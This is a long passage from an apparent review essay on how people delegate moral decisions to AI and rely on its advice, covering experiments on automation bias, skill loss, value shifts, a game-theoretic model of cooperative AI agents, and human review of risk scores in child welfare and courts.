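ChatGPT came closer to carrying out the decision than to making it, like the programs that misreported die rolls for participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiments. In both cases, using a machine seems to have made a selfish choice easier. Participants in the donation experiment faced no such temptation, which may be why so many of them gave a reason other than responsibility.

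Delegating can also affect how other people behave. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had 2,905 people play five standard economic games in pairs. One player in each pair could have ChatGPT's support, but the winnings always went to the human players. People let ChatGPT decide 38 per cent of the time when the other player would know, and 42 per cent of the time when the other player would not.

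People treated an opponent worse when ChatGPT made the opponent's decisions. They trusted and cooperated less, and expected earnings fell by 6 per cent on average. The loss was largest, at 10 per cent, in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Players made lower offers even though a real person would receive the money.

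Players behaved much the same whether the opponent had chosen to use ChatGPT or the computer had imposed it at random, so they were apparently not punishing anyone for delegating. In a questionnaire, they also rated open delegation as fairly appropriate. Dvorak and colleagues tried having ChatGPT follow the opponent's answers to seven questions about personality, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, but this made no difference. When players could not tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved as they would towards a person. Not all of the games pose a moral question, since in one, players only had to pick the same word. Still, the results suggest that people can find delegation acceptable and yet feel less obliged to someone who delegates.

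### What people want to keep for themselves

In everyday life people can do a task themselves, share it or give it up entirely. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults about this choice between April and July 2026 for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026). The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

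Respondents rated how much an AI should do on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 4 (everything). Travel scored highest at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51, and 32 per cent of answers about these tasks said the AI should do nothing, twice the share for all tasks. Creative work, medicine and professional support also scored below average. Respondents trusted an AI agent less than a human worker, and they trusted a human worker about as much as a person and an AI working together.

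The question asked people to suppose that the AI could do the whole task, so doubts about its competence should not have held them back. Such doubts probably still did, because trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people would hand over. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to hand over less. Concern about privacy varied between areas, but it didn't predict people's preferences once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors.

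Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement also described how it should work. For support in emotional distress, 92 per cent of the descriptions had the AI helping or working alongside them, for example as a "sounding board". For scheduling appointments, 77 per cent had it do the job for them. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Only 8.8 per cent of the descriptions explicitly mentioned review, approval or a right to overrule, though other respondents may have taken their final say for granted or not thought about it.

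These respondents all had experience with AI, and 62 per cent viewed it positively, so their reluctance about emotional support is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity. The high score for communication is harder to interpret, because communication includes both translating a letter and deciding what to tell a friend, and only the second involves much moral judgment. Because the survey was organised by areas of life, it can't show how much of that judgment people meant to hand over.

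### Advice with and without a label

Asking a machine for advice is a smaller step than delegating a decision to it, and people's reactions to the advice depend heavily on whether they have read it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column where the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters after showing it one of Appiah's replies to match his style. The 642 participants in the main experiment imagined themselves as the letter writer.

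| What participants saw | What they answered | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would they rather have advice from a human expert or an AI? | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with labels | Which is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without labels | Which is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

The question changed along with the information, so we can't conclude that reading the advice won people over. A person can find the machine's answer more useful and still prefer to consult a human. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this. The comparison between the last two rows is cleaner because only the labels differ. It indicates that knowing the source lowered the AI's figure by about seven percentage points.

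In an earlier test without labels, a panel of academics and clergy also preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's, choosing it 55.5 per cent of the time, although the panel was too small to rule out chance. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025) likewise found that Americans rated ethical advice from the later model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than an expert's.

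Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its finding a "cultural average", according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026). If he is right, the ratings show that the advice is agreeable but not that it is good. An answer close to what most people already think will please most readers, even when most people are wrong.

In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI but still moved their judgments towards the AI's recommendations. They moved further when its advice appealed to duties and rules than when it was utilitarian. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* adds that people expect AI to be more utilitarian than human advisers and trust it less for that reason. People may therefore be averse to AI advice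 partly because of the kind of morality they expect from a machine, which developers could change more easily than its lack of feelings.

People also don't seem to need a good argument. The 1,269 participants in *Justification optional* accepted a chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma no more readily with reasons than without them, and the same was true when they believed the adviser was a person. One explanation is that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. This fits the donation experiment, in which people delegated to an AI they knew nothing about, and it makes the appeal to a "better decision" look more like a justification. Disclosure may not help either. The Rotterdam School of Management describes a study in which people followed unethical advice just as much when they knew it came from an AI.

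### Religious people and chatbots

In two surveys of 695 Americans in 2025, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) found that the more often people prayed and attended services, the more often they asked chatbots for moral advice. The correlations, reported in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The link remained after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income and politics. It may seem surprising, since religious people already have scripture and clergy to guide them, and Pope Leo XIV has warned against treating AI as an oracle.

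The main explanation seems to be that religious people ask everyone for moral advice more often. Zheng and colleagues measured how often participants consulted 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, and this general habit accounted for most of the link. A belief that chatbots have authority on moral questions accounted for some of the rest. A belief in objective moral truth, which the researchers had thought might make people less particular about who conveys it, explained almost none of it. Because participants answered all the questions at once, the surveys can't establish that religious practice causes the habit of asking.

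For many of these people a chatbot is probably one more adviser among several, but some give its advice more weight. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, 34 per cent of practising Christians in the United States agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 30 per cent of all adults. Yet 73 per cent of the practising Christians worried that AI would cause people to lose their faith. Evidently people may consult a machine even if they worry about what machines will do to people in general.

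### Deciders, onlookers and the people affected

Hüholt and Szech think their results conflict with the older ones largely because the participants had different roles. Bigman and Gray's participants were onlookers, who could insist on a human decision without having to make it, as the donors would have had to. Freisinger and Schneider found something similar in a 2024 study of an imaginary layoff, which Hüholt and Szech cite. People who were deciding on their own behalf were relatively willing to leave the choice to AI, while the people affected by it preferred a human. In interviews, the main reason for delegating was relief from responsibility.

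Role can't be the whole explanation, because the participants who imagined writing to The Ethicist were also deciders, and they still preferred a human adviser nearly three times out of four. The human option was an expert for them but a stranger for the donors. Bigman and Gray also compared machines with human experts, a doctor and a parole board. People seem to prefer a human expert to an AI, and an AI to a random person. But someone wondering at midnight whether to leave a partner has no ethicist to call, so preferring human experts does little to keep that person from using a chatbot.

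Attitudes may also have softened since 2018 as people got used to chatbots, but people in the 2026 survey were still reluctant, at least about emotional support. And the studies measured different things. A person can consistently think that machines should not decide who gets parole, find a chatbot's advice useful, and let an AI pick between two good charities.

If a person's role matters as much as Hüholt and Szech believe, opinion polls are a poor guide to what institutions will do. Most people who answer a poll about child protection are onlookers. In Allegheny County, a supervisor with a hard case might welcome a machine's decision, and the supervisor, unlike the parent, can delegate the decision.

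## How reliance grows with use

A supervisor who checks every score in her first week with a new system may check far fewer after a thousand calls. Surveys and short experiments miss this change because they record how people treat a machine on a single day. Over months or years, people may stop checking a system that rarely causes trouble, lose the skills they need to work without it, or come to share its leanings. Some kinds of people may also benefit more from AI than others, which could change the mix of values in a population even if no individual's values change.

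Most evidence on checking and skill comes from tasks with correct answers, such as puzzles, computer commands and medical images. Research on shifting values and on selection between people deals with values directly, but the experiments on shifting values are short and the work on selection is purely theoretical.

### Adopting an answer without checking it

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The paper contrasts this with offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking, as when they use a calculator to plan a budget. Its experiments used puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs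 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven such puzzles, and about two-thirds could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

| Help available | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| A chatbot that gave the right answer | 71.0% |
| A chatbot that gave the wrong answer | 31.5% |

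People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People with access to it were more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, against 65 for people without it), although about half of its answers to them were wrong.

The 80 per cent figure overstates how much judgment people gave up, because people often make the chatbot's mistakes unaided. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, though it includes people who never opened the chatbot. A second experiment separated people who used the chatbot at least twice. Without a time limit, they solved 80 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The whole group solved 47 per cent when the chatbot was unavailable.

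People deferred to the chatbot less when they had a reason to be careful. In a third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among participants without rewards or feedback. But such rewards and feedback are possible only when a question has a correct answer. A supervisor in Allegheny County may learn that a child came to harm after she closed a call, but she can't learn from feedback whether she was wrong to accept that risk to spare other families a visit.

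Each participant attended one session, so the experiments show how readily people rely on AI but not whether they rely on it more over time. Shaw and Nave also list moral judgment as still to be tested.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) comes closer to value-laden decisions. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. Some steps, such as deciding what to measure or how to read ambiguous evidence, have more than one reasonable answer, and the choice depends on the analyst's experience and values. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose it 86 per cent of the time. Because there were two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time.

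An analyst who finds both options acceptable loses little by taking the one the agent prefers, so the result doesn't prove that the analysts were careless. But it does mean that whoever shapes the agent's preferences largely decides such questions. Which family records to include in Allegheny County's model was such a question.

### Earned trust and inattention

When Anthropic collected data on the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it work without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per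 cent for new users.

Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users check less because they trust an agent that has proved reliable, but they still pay attention.

Other explanations are possible. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that some users may simply have been adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. The extra interruptions are also weak evidence that users are paying attention, since anyone who stops approving steps in advance has more occasion to interrupt.

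Approval rates can rise because a system has earned people's trust or because people have stopped paying attention. To tell which, researchers have to test whether people still treat a dangerous action differently from a safe one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people reject 3 per cent of all requests, most of which are probably harmless. Testers who had already answered 50 requests therefore blocked dangerous commands only slightly more often than users reject requests in general, which suggests inattention.

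The testers weren't working on their own projects, however, and had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who click through requests without reading them may have reached the fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a change to its product. In August 2026 it replaced most of these requests with an automated check, by default, for new sessions on several plans. Later records will be harder to interpret, because a user who approves no requests may have kept the default rather than chosen to stop reviewing them.

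People were much less passive about plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presented. A plan shows the aims of the work more clearly than a single command does, so people may be saving their attention for what matters to them. This is mildly reassuring about value-laden decisions, but some of them never appear in a plan. A user might approve an email assistant's plan to answer urgent messages first, and the assistant would then decide what counts as urgent in hundreds of small steps that the user has stopped reading.

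Even people who want to stay alert may struggle to. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that most tools show when they are failing. A cracked shovel looks cracked, and radiologists learn to recognise a scan that went wrong because the patient didn't hold their breath. But an AI system's bad output usually looks just like its good output. Buijsman and colleagues recommend warning users when a case differs greatly from the system's training data. Such a warning would help with a misread scan, but it would miss typical cases, where the system can still weigh values in a way the user would reject.

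The example of NarxCare, a system that estimates whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted, suggests another reason why people stop objecting. Doctors who prescribe more than the system advises may be labelled overprescribers, and they risk losing their licence or being prosecuted. Some doctors may therefore always comply to avoid these risks, even if they are still paying attention and don't trust the system.

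### Loss of skill

Someone who has lost the skill to judge a recommendation gains little by checking it. The best-known evidence of such a loss is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Shaw and Nave summarise this line of research as showing that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI's recommendations can become worse at diagnosis without it. The colonoscopy study covered several medical centres, but it was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so changes in their patients or workload could explain part of the result.

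*Autonomy by Design* collects similar findings from other professions. Auditors who had worked mainly with support software were less able to perform audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Doctors who had relied on decision support were less confident in their own diagnoses. Lower confidence can increase reliance even if the doctor's skill is intact, because a doctor who doubts her judgment is less likely to overrule a machine that is wrong.

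People who rely on a tool can also fail to learn the skill themselves. Students who reviewed one another's work with an AI tool gave concrete, relevant suggestions, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the researchers took the tool away. The study didn't measure long-term effects, so it shows that the students hadn't learned to review as well without the tool, but not that the tool had made them worse at reviewing.

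Some of these losses may be worth accepting. Calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic, and few people mind. Buijsman and colleagues think a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if the code is better than before. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions. They also think the loss depends on people's role. In one trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and either could send the patient for further tests. The arrangement saved work and improved detection, and the radiologist kept practising the whole task. Allegheny County could do something similar by having screeners record their own recommendation before they see the score.

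None of these studies measured moral skill. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that systematic research on how repeatedly delegating to language models affects people's ability to deliberate for themselves is "almost entirely absent". Vallor's prediction of moral deskilling still depends on her theory of how people learn to be good and on an analogy with technical work.

The analogy could overstate or understate how much skill supervisors lose. A doctor performs colonoscopies only at work, but a supervisor who lets a risk score decide her hardest cases still makes moral judgments at home and among friends, and that may be enough practice to maintain the skill. But a doctor may later learn of a missed growth, while nothing comparable alerts a supervisor who no longer notices what a visit does to a parent. Researchers could give the same written cases to supervisors with and without long experience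 of a risk score, and compare which considerations each group mentions. They wouldn't have to agree on the right decision.

### When a change of values is not a person's own

People change their values throughout their lives, often for the better. Buijsman and colleagues ask when such a change is *authentic*, meaning that the new values are really the person's own. Many philosophers judge authenticity by whether a person wholeheartedly endorses what moves them at a given moment. On this view, a manager who cares about fairness acts inauthentically if she unknowingly uses a biased program to choose whom to interview. But this test doesn't consider how she came to hold her values. If years of using the program have made her care less about fairness, she may wholeheartedly endorse its choices and so pass the test.

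Buijsman and colleagues therefore look at how people came to have their values. They propose that a change in someone's values is authentic only if the person can at least become aware of it. Otherwise, the person can't judge whether the change fits their *practical identity*, the central commitments that guide how they see the world and act.

A 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues has been cited as early evidence that AI can change people's opinions. Participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. They argued for that side more often than people who wrote without help, and they also leaned towards it when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

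The other experiment tested whether an AI's influence persists after people stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify medical images and gave some of the participants help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those participants still made more errors than the others after the researchers removed the AI.

Neither experiment shows a lasting change of values. Vicente and Matute's participants learned to misread images, which is a factual error, and completed only one task without the AI. In the other experiment, the question about social media was partly about values, but participants gave their opinions right after writing, when their own arguments were fresh in their minds. Buijsman and colleagues expect such effects to last longer and build up with repeated use, which is reasonable, but neither experiment tested it.

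The experiments also fit the proposed condition less well than they seem to, because the condition is that people must be *able* to become aware of a change, whereas Jakesch and colleagues found that most people *were* unaware of the slant. Someone who read about the study the next day could learn of the slant and reconsider. If that is enough, few changes are inauthentic. But if people must notice a change as it happens, then most of what they absorb from parents, friends and home towns is inauthentic too.

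The philosopher Aboodi made a different objection in 2025, arguing that these shifts may be a problem if they result from manipulation but not in their own right. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, reply that alienation from one's own identity is a problem designers should take into account. Suppose a user gradually picks up a chatbot's preference for self-protection over loyalty, which its developers never intended. If nobody has manipulated her, Aboodi would not object to the change itself, but Buijsman and colleagues would, provided she had no way of noticing it.

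Aboodi also objects that worrying about authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Buijsman and colleagues think people elsewhere have more reason to worry, because language models tend to reflect American values. Both can be true. People in a society that puts little weight on individual autonomy may still object when their children pick up American ideas about family duty from a chatbot, though they might describe this as harm to the community.

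An inauthentic change in values is also harder to undo than a lost skill. A doctor can regain a skill by practising without the AI, but a person whose values have changed would have to use the new values to decide which set to trust. As a precaution, people can write down their own views before consulting a chatbot, then check a year later whether their views have moved towards its advice.

Such comparisons get harder as more people use the same systems. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a loop in which people's behaviour provides the data for language models, the models' advice changes how people behave, and developers train the next models on the result. Developers can filter out machine-written text, but the filter would keep what a person writes in her own words after taking a model's advice. Eventually researchers may struggle to find people whose values AI has not influenced, and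 without such a comparison group they can't measure how much everyone else has changed.

### How an AI that only cooperates could lose its users

The values in a society can also change because people who hold certain values become rarer. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, built a mathematical model in which this happens because of an AI that always behaves well. In the model, strangers meet in random pairs for a single deal, and each has an AI agent that either cooperates or cheats. With the payoffs that Ao and Wu use as an illustration, each person earns:

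| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You cheat | 5 | 1 |

Selfish people care only about these earnings, so they always cheat if they can. *Conditional cooperators* get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate. For them, mutual cooperation is worth 6, more than the 5 they could get by cheating. But they would rather cheat than cooperate with someone who cheats, and nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

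Let q be the chance that the other person cooperates. For a conditional cooperator, cooperating is worth 6q on average, and cheating is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1. Cooperating is therefore better only if q is more than one-half. Since selfish people never cooperate, cooperation can't get started if fewer than half of the population are conditional cooperators. Everyone then cheats and earns 1.

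Ao and Wu next let people choose between an unrestricted agent and a "moral" AI that can only cooperate, and assume everyone can see which one the other person has chosen. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it won't cheat and so cooperates, while a selfish person cheats. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, the first of them to adopt the moral AI gets 6x on average, compared with 1 for keeping an unrestricted agent. Adopting it is therefore the better choice if x is more than one-sixth.

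Suppose 100 people in a population of 300 are conditional cooperators. Some of them will adopt the moral AI, but not all. Those who don't can still cooperate with those who do, so committing oneself brings an advantage only in meetings with conditional cooperators who haven't committed. That advantage shrinks as more people adopt the moral AI, and it disappears once 60 of the 100 have done so. Average earnings are then:

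| Group | People | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 60 | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperators with an unrestricted agent | 40 | 1.4 |
| Selfish people | 200 | 1.8 |

Nobody earns less than before, and some people who previously didn't dare to cooperate now do. But selfish people gain most, because they collect 5 whenever they meet a moral AI. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings gradually becomes more common, as could happen if people imitate those who do well. When conditional cooperators have declined from a third of the population to a quarter, the share of people using the moral AI has halved, from 20 to 10 per cent. When they are down to a sixth, nobody uses it. Everyone then cheats and earns 1, as they did at the start, but there are half as many conditional cooperators. Without the moral AI, they would still have been a third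 of the population, since both types were earning the same.

Some imperfections in the technology would limit the damage and others would make it worse. If people could recognise a moral AI only half the time, they would benefit from adopting it only if more than a third of the population were conditional cooperators. In the example, nobody would adopt it and the 100 would remain. If the restriction occasionally failed and left the user free to cheat, the moral AI would be slightly more attractive. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, people would keep using it until conditional cooperators made up about 15.5 per cent of the population, instead of 16.7 per cent.

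### What changes when people can refuse to deal

In the basic model, people have to go through with every deal, even if they can see that the other side's agent is free to cheat. Ao and Wu then let either person walk away after seeing the other's choice of AI, in which case both receive a fixed amount below 3. This makes a much better outcome possible, in which everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish person with an unrestricted agent would then find no partners and earn less than 3, so selfish people do better by adopting the moral AI too. Everyone earns 3, and conditional cooperators no longer become rarer.

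This outcome is possible whatever the share of conditional cooperators, but it depends on people expecting one another to refuse. Outcomes in which selfish people do better remain possible, and the right to refuse can even create new ones. If walking away brings only 0.5, such outcomes can arise when one person in ten is a conditional cooperator. In the basic model, nobody would adopt the moral AI or suffer for it at that level. The model doesn't predict which outcome a society would reach.

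Ao and Wu offer no data that this happens in practice. The model also leaves out much of what protects honest people in real life. People often deal with the same partners again, ask about a stranger's reputation, and sue those who break a contract. It is unknown how quickly the two types would become more or less common. If people copy the business habits of successful rivals, the change might take years, but if parents pass these dispositions on to their children, it would take generations.

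Ao and Wu's model is about which AI agents survive. It doesn't explain why people would rely on AI more, either, since everyone in it uses an agent from beginning to end. In the model, the moral AI is worth having because of its moral limit, and it loses its users only because their trustworthiness enriches people who aren't trustworthy. This result is unusual, because competition between companies or states is often thought to favour AI without moral limits on the grounds that such limits are a handicap.

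Some of the conditions for the model already exist. AI systems differ in whether they will cheat, and one emerging standard for communication between agents requires each agent to present a card with details such as its provider and version. The card doesn't yet certify what the agent is unable to do, so a stranger can't rely on it as the model assumes. A marketplace could avoid this problem by admitting only agents that cannot cheat.

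## Whether human approval keeps a decision human

Institutions that use automated systems for serious decisions often require a person to confirm each recommendation before it takes effect. They hope to combine the machine's speed with human judgment. That works only if the person would notice a reason to refuse and act on it.

### Formal and real authority

Long before AI systems could make proposals, economists studied this problem in companies, where managers approve proposals from their staff. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over many decisions that top executives effectively control.

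In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate studies several possible projects and recommends one, and his superior can overrule him. If she has studied the projects herself, she picks her favorite. If she hasn't, she does best to accept his proposal, because some of the projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. The subordinate then has real authority, although he has neither deceived nor pressured her.

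The cost to the superior depends on how closely their aims match. Let E be the chance that she has informed herself, e the chance that he has, and B her gain from the project she would choose if she knew everything. His favourite project gives her, on average, a share α of that gain. Leaving out the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Each time she approves an informed proposal unread, she loses nothing if α is 1 and half of the possible gain if α is 0.5.

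Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including an overloaded superior, urgent decisions and a superior's reputation for not interfering. They see a benefit in this, since staff put more effort into finding good projects when they don't expect to be overruled. This benefit is mostly absent when the subordinate is software, because a risk model runs the same way whether or not a supervisor trusts it.

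Their model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it. A risk-scoring system, by contrast, usually produces a score for every case, including cases unlike any in its records. An official who approves the score unread may therefore be relying on a system that has no better information than she does.

### An official with 480 cases

Suppose an official needs 10 minutes to judge a case and works 480 minutes a day, so she can judge 48 cases. If a system sends her 480 recommendations a day and she has to sign off on all of them, she can judge only one in ten, and the system in effect decides the other 432.

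In the formula, E is 0.1, and e is 1 if the system always has the relevant information. The official then achieves 91 per cent of what she could by studying every case if α is 0.9, and 55 per cent if it is 0.5. When a decision is value-laden, α depends largely on whether the system weighs outcomes as she would, which she can't find out by signing.

If a reviewer has time to study only 48 of 480 recommendations, she would do better to pick them at random than to study only the cases that the system marks as difficult, which would teach her nothing about the rest. Spending one minute on every case wouldn't help if a minute is too short to form a view. If she overrules the system in 6 of the 48 random cases, she can estimate that she would also have overruled about 54 of the other 432, which gives her grounds to ask for more staff or a different system.

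Sorting cases by difficulty can still work if people set the criteria. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports to Allegheny County, only 200 depended on whose values prevailed. At the same proportion, 96 of the 480 cases here would. Two officials could judge those in a day, whereas judging all 480 in a day would take ten officials.

### People who follow wrong advice

Overload gives even a careful official a reason to approve recommendations unread. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking, also affects people who have time to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag.

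Automation bias is hard to measure because people may agree with a machine for good reasons. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often people agree with the AI, which includes cases where they would have reached the same conclusion alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, discusses a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone judges correctly at first and then switches to the machine's wrong answer.

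Rosbach and colleagues (2024) applied the stricter measure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved the experts' accuracy overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make them more serious. The experts had judged each image before they saw the advice, so the figure may understate the problem for people who see the recommendation first.

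A small amount of extra work can also discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Allegheny County's high-risk default could have a similar effect, because it applies unless someone overrides it.

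*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites older studies that found the same tendency in other settings. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. In flight experiments from 1999, people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explaining a system's recommendations, an obvious remedy for over-reliance, can increase it. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. That condition is hard to meet for a question of value, where an explanation can make a recommendation sound reasonable but can't show that it is right. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation works better, but an official with 480 cases has no time to decide each one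 first.

### How a score changes what people weigh

A recommendation can also influence people without leading them into a factual mistake. Psychologists distinguish between how well someone tells cases apart and how much evidence they want before saying yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured both. Without recommendations, people wanted fairly strong evidence. Recommendations made people more willing to say yes, a change that measuring performance alone would have missed. Experts told cases apart better than novices did, but recommendations lowered their threshold just as much.

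Green and Chen (2021) found a similar effect on public decisions in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. In a simulation, 2,140 members of the public decided whether to release defendants before trial and whether to grant government loans. In both settings, the risk of a bad outcome is only one consideration. Jailing a defendant takes away his freedom, and refusing a loan withholds help from someone who may need it. A better forecast should change people's estimate of the risk, but not how much weight they give it relative to these other considerations.

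In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who saw a risk score for defendants reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, and this shift raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In a loan setting, the score made participants more cautious, which cut government aid by 8.3 per cent. These shifts worked against the potential benefits of more accurate predictions.

Such a change can be large when many cases lie near the threshold. In the example of 1,000 reports, a supervisor who considers a missed child twice as bad as a needless visit would send investigators to 100 families. If working with risk scores led her to act as though a missed child were four times as bad, she would send them to 300. She could truthfully say that she had made every decision herself, even though nobody, including the developers, had chosen the new ratio.

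Green and Chen's participants were laypeople deciding about strangers in an experiment, and trained officials may have firmer priorities. The shift could also be an improvement if people had previously given risk too little weight. But a county that wanted its staff to give risk more weight could say so publicly, and residents could object.

### When officials overrule the score

Officials do reject scores, and some of the best evidence comes from Allegheny County. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined hotline decisions from a period when the tool displayed some scores incorrectly. Staff changed their behaviour after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they followed its recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had other evidence, including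 what the caller told them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had informed themselves and so kept real authority.

Overrides also affected who received a visit. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of the county's decisions and interviewed the staff. If the algorithm had decided alone, the gap in investigation rates between reports about black and white children would have been 20 per cent. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. They said they considered the family's whole situation and corrected for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

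Some judges hardly use such tools. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a score meant to inform sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it useless. The study attributes this mainly to local habits and how the courts presented the score, and less to fear of automation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial in Wisconsin that varied whether a judge saw a pretrial risk score. Preliminary data showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This weighs against Green and Chen's results, but findings from one judge can't be generalised to the profession.

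Kentucky made a risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges at first adjusted to the tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier practice. This may count as a success for the judges' judgment, but less so for the legislators', who had wanted the tool to change how judges set bail. The judges partly undid that choice case by case.

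Overriding a score can make a decision less fair. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from a lenient recommendation more often for black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores. So an override shows that a person still controls the decision, but not that they are deciding well.

Unlike the official with 480 cases, these officials had some time to think about each case, often had evidence the software didn't have, and belonged to professions that expect them to use their own judgment. The testers who approved a coding agent's commands one after another had none of these advantages, and they let most dangerous commands through.

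### Maven and the school in Minab

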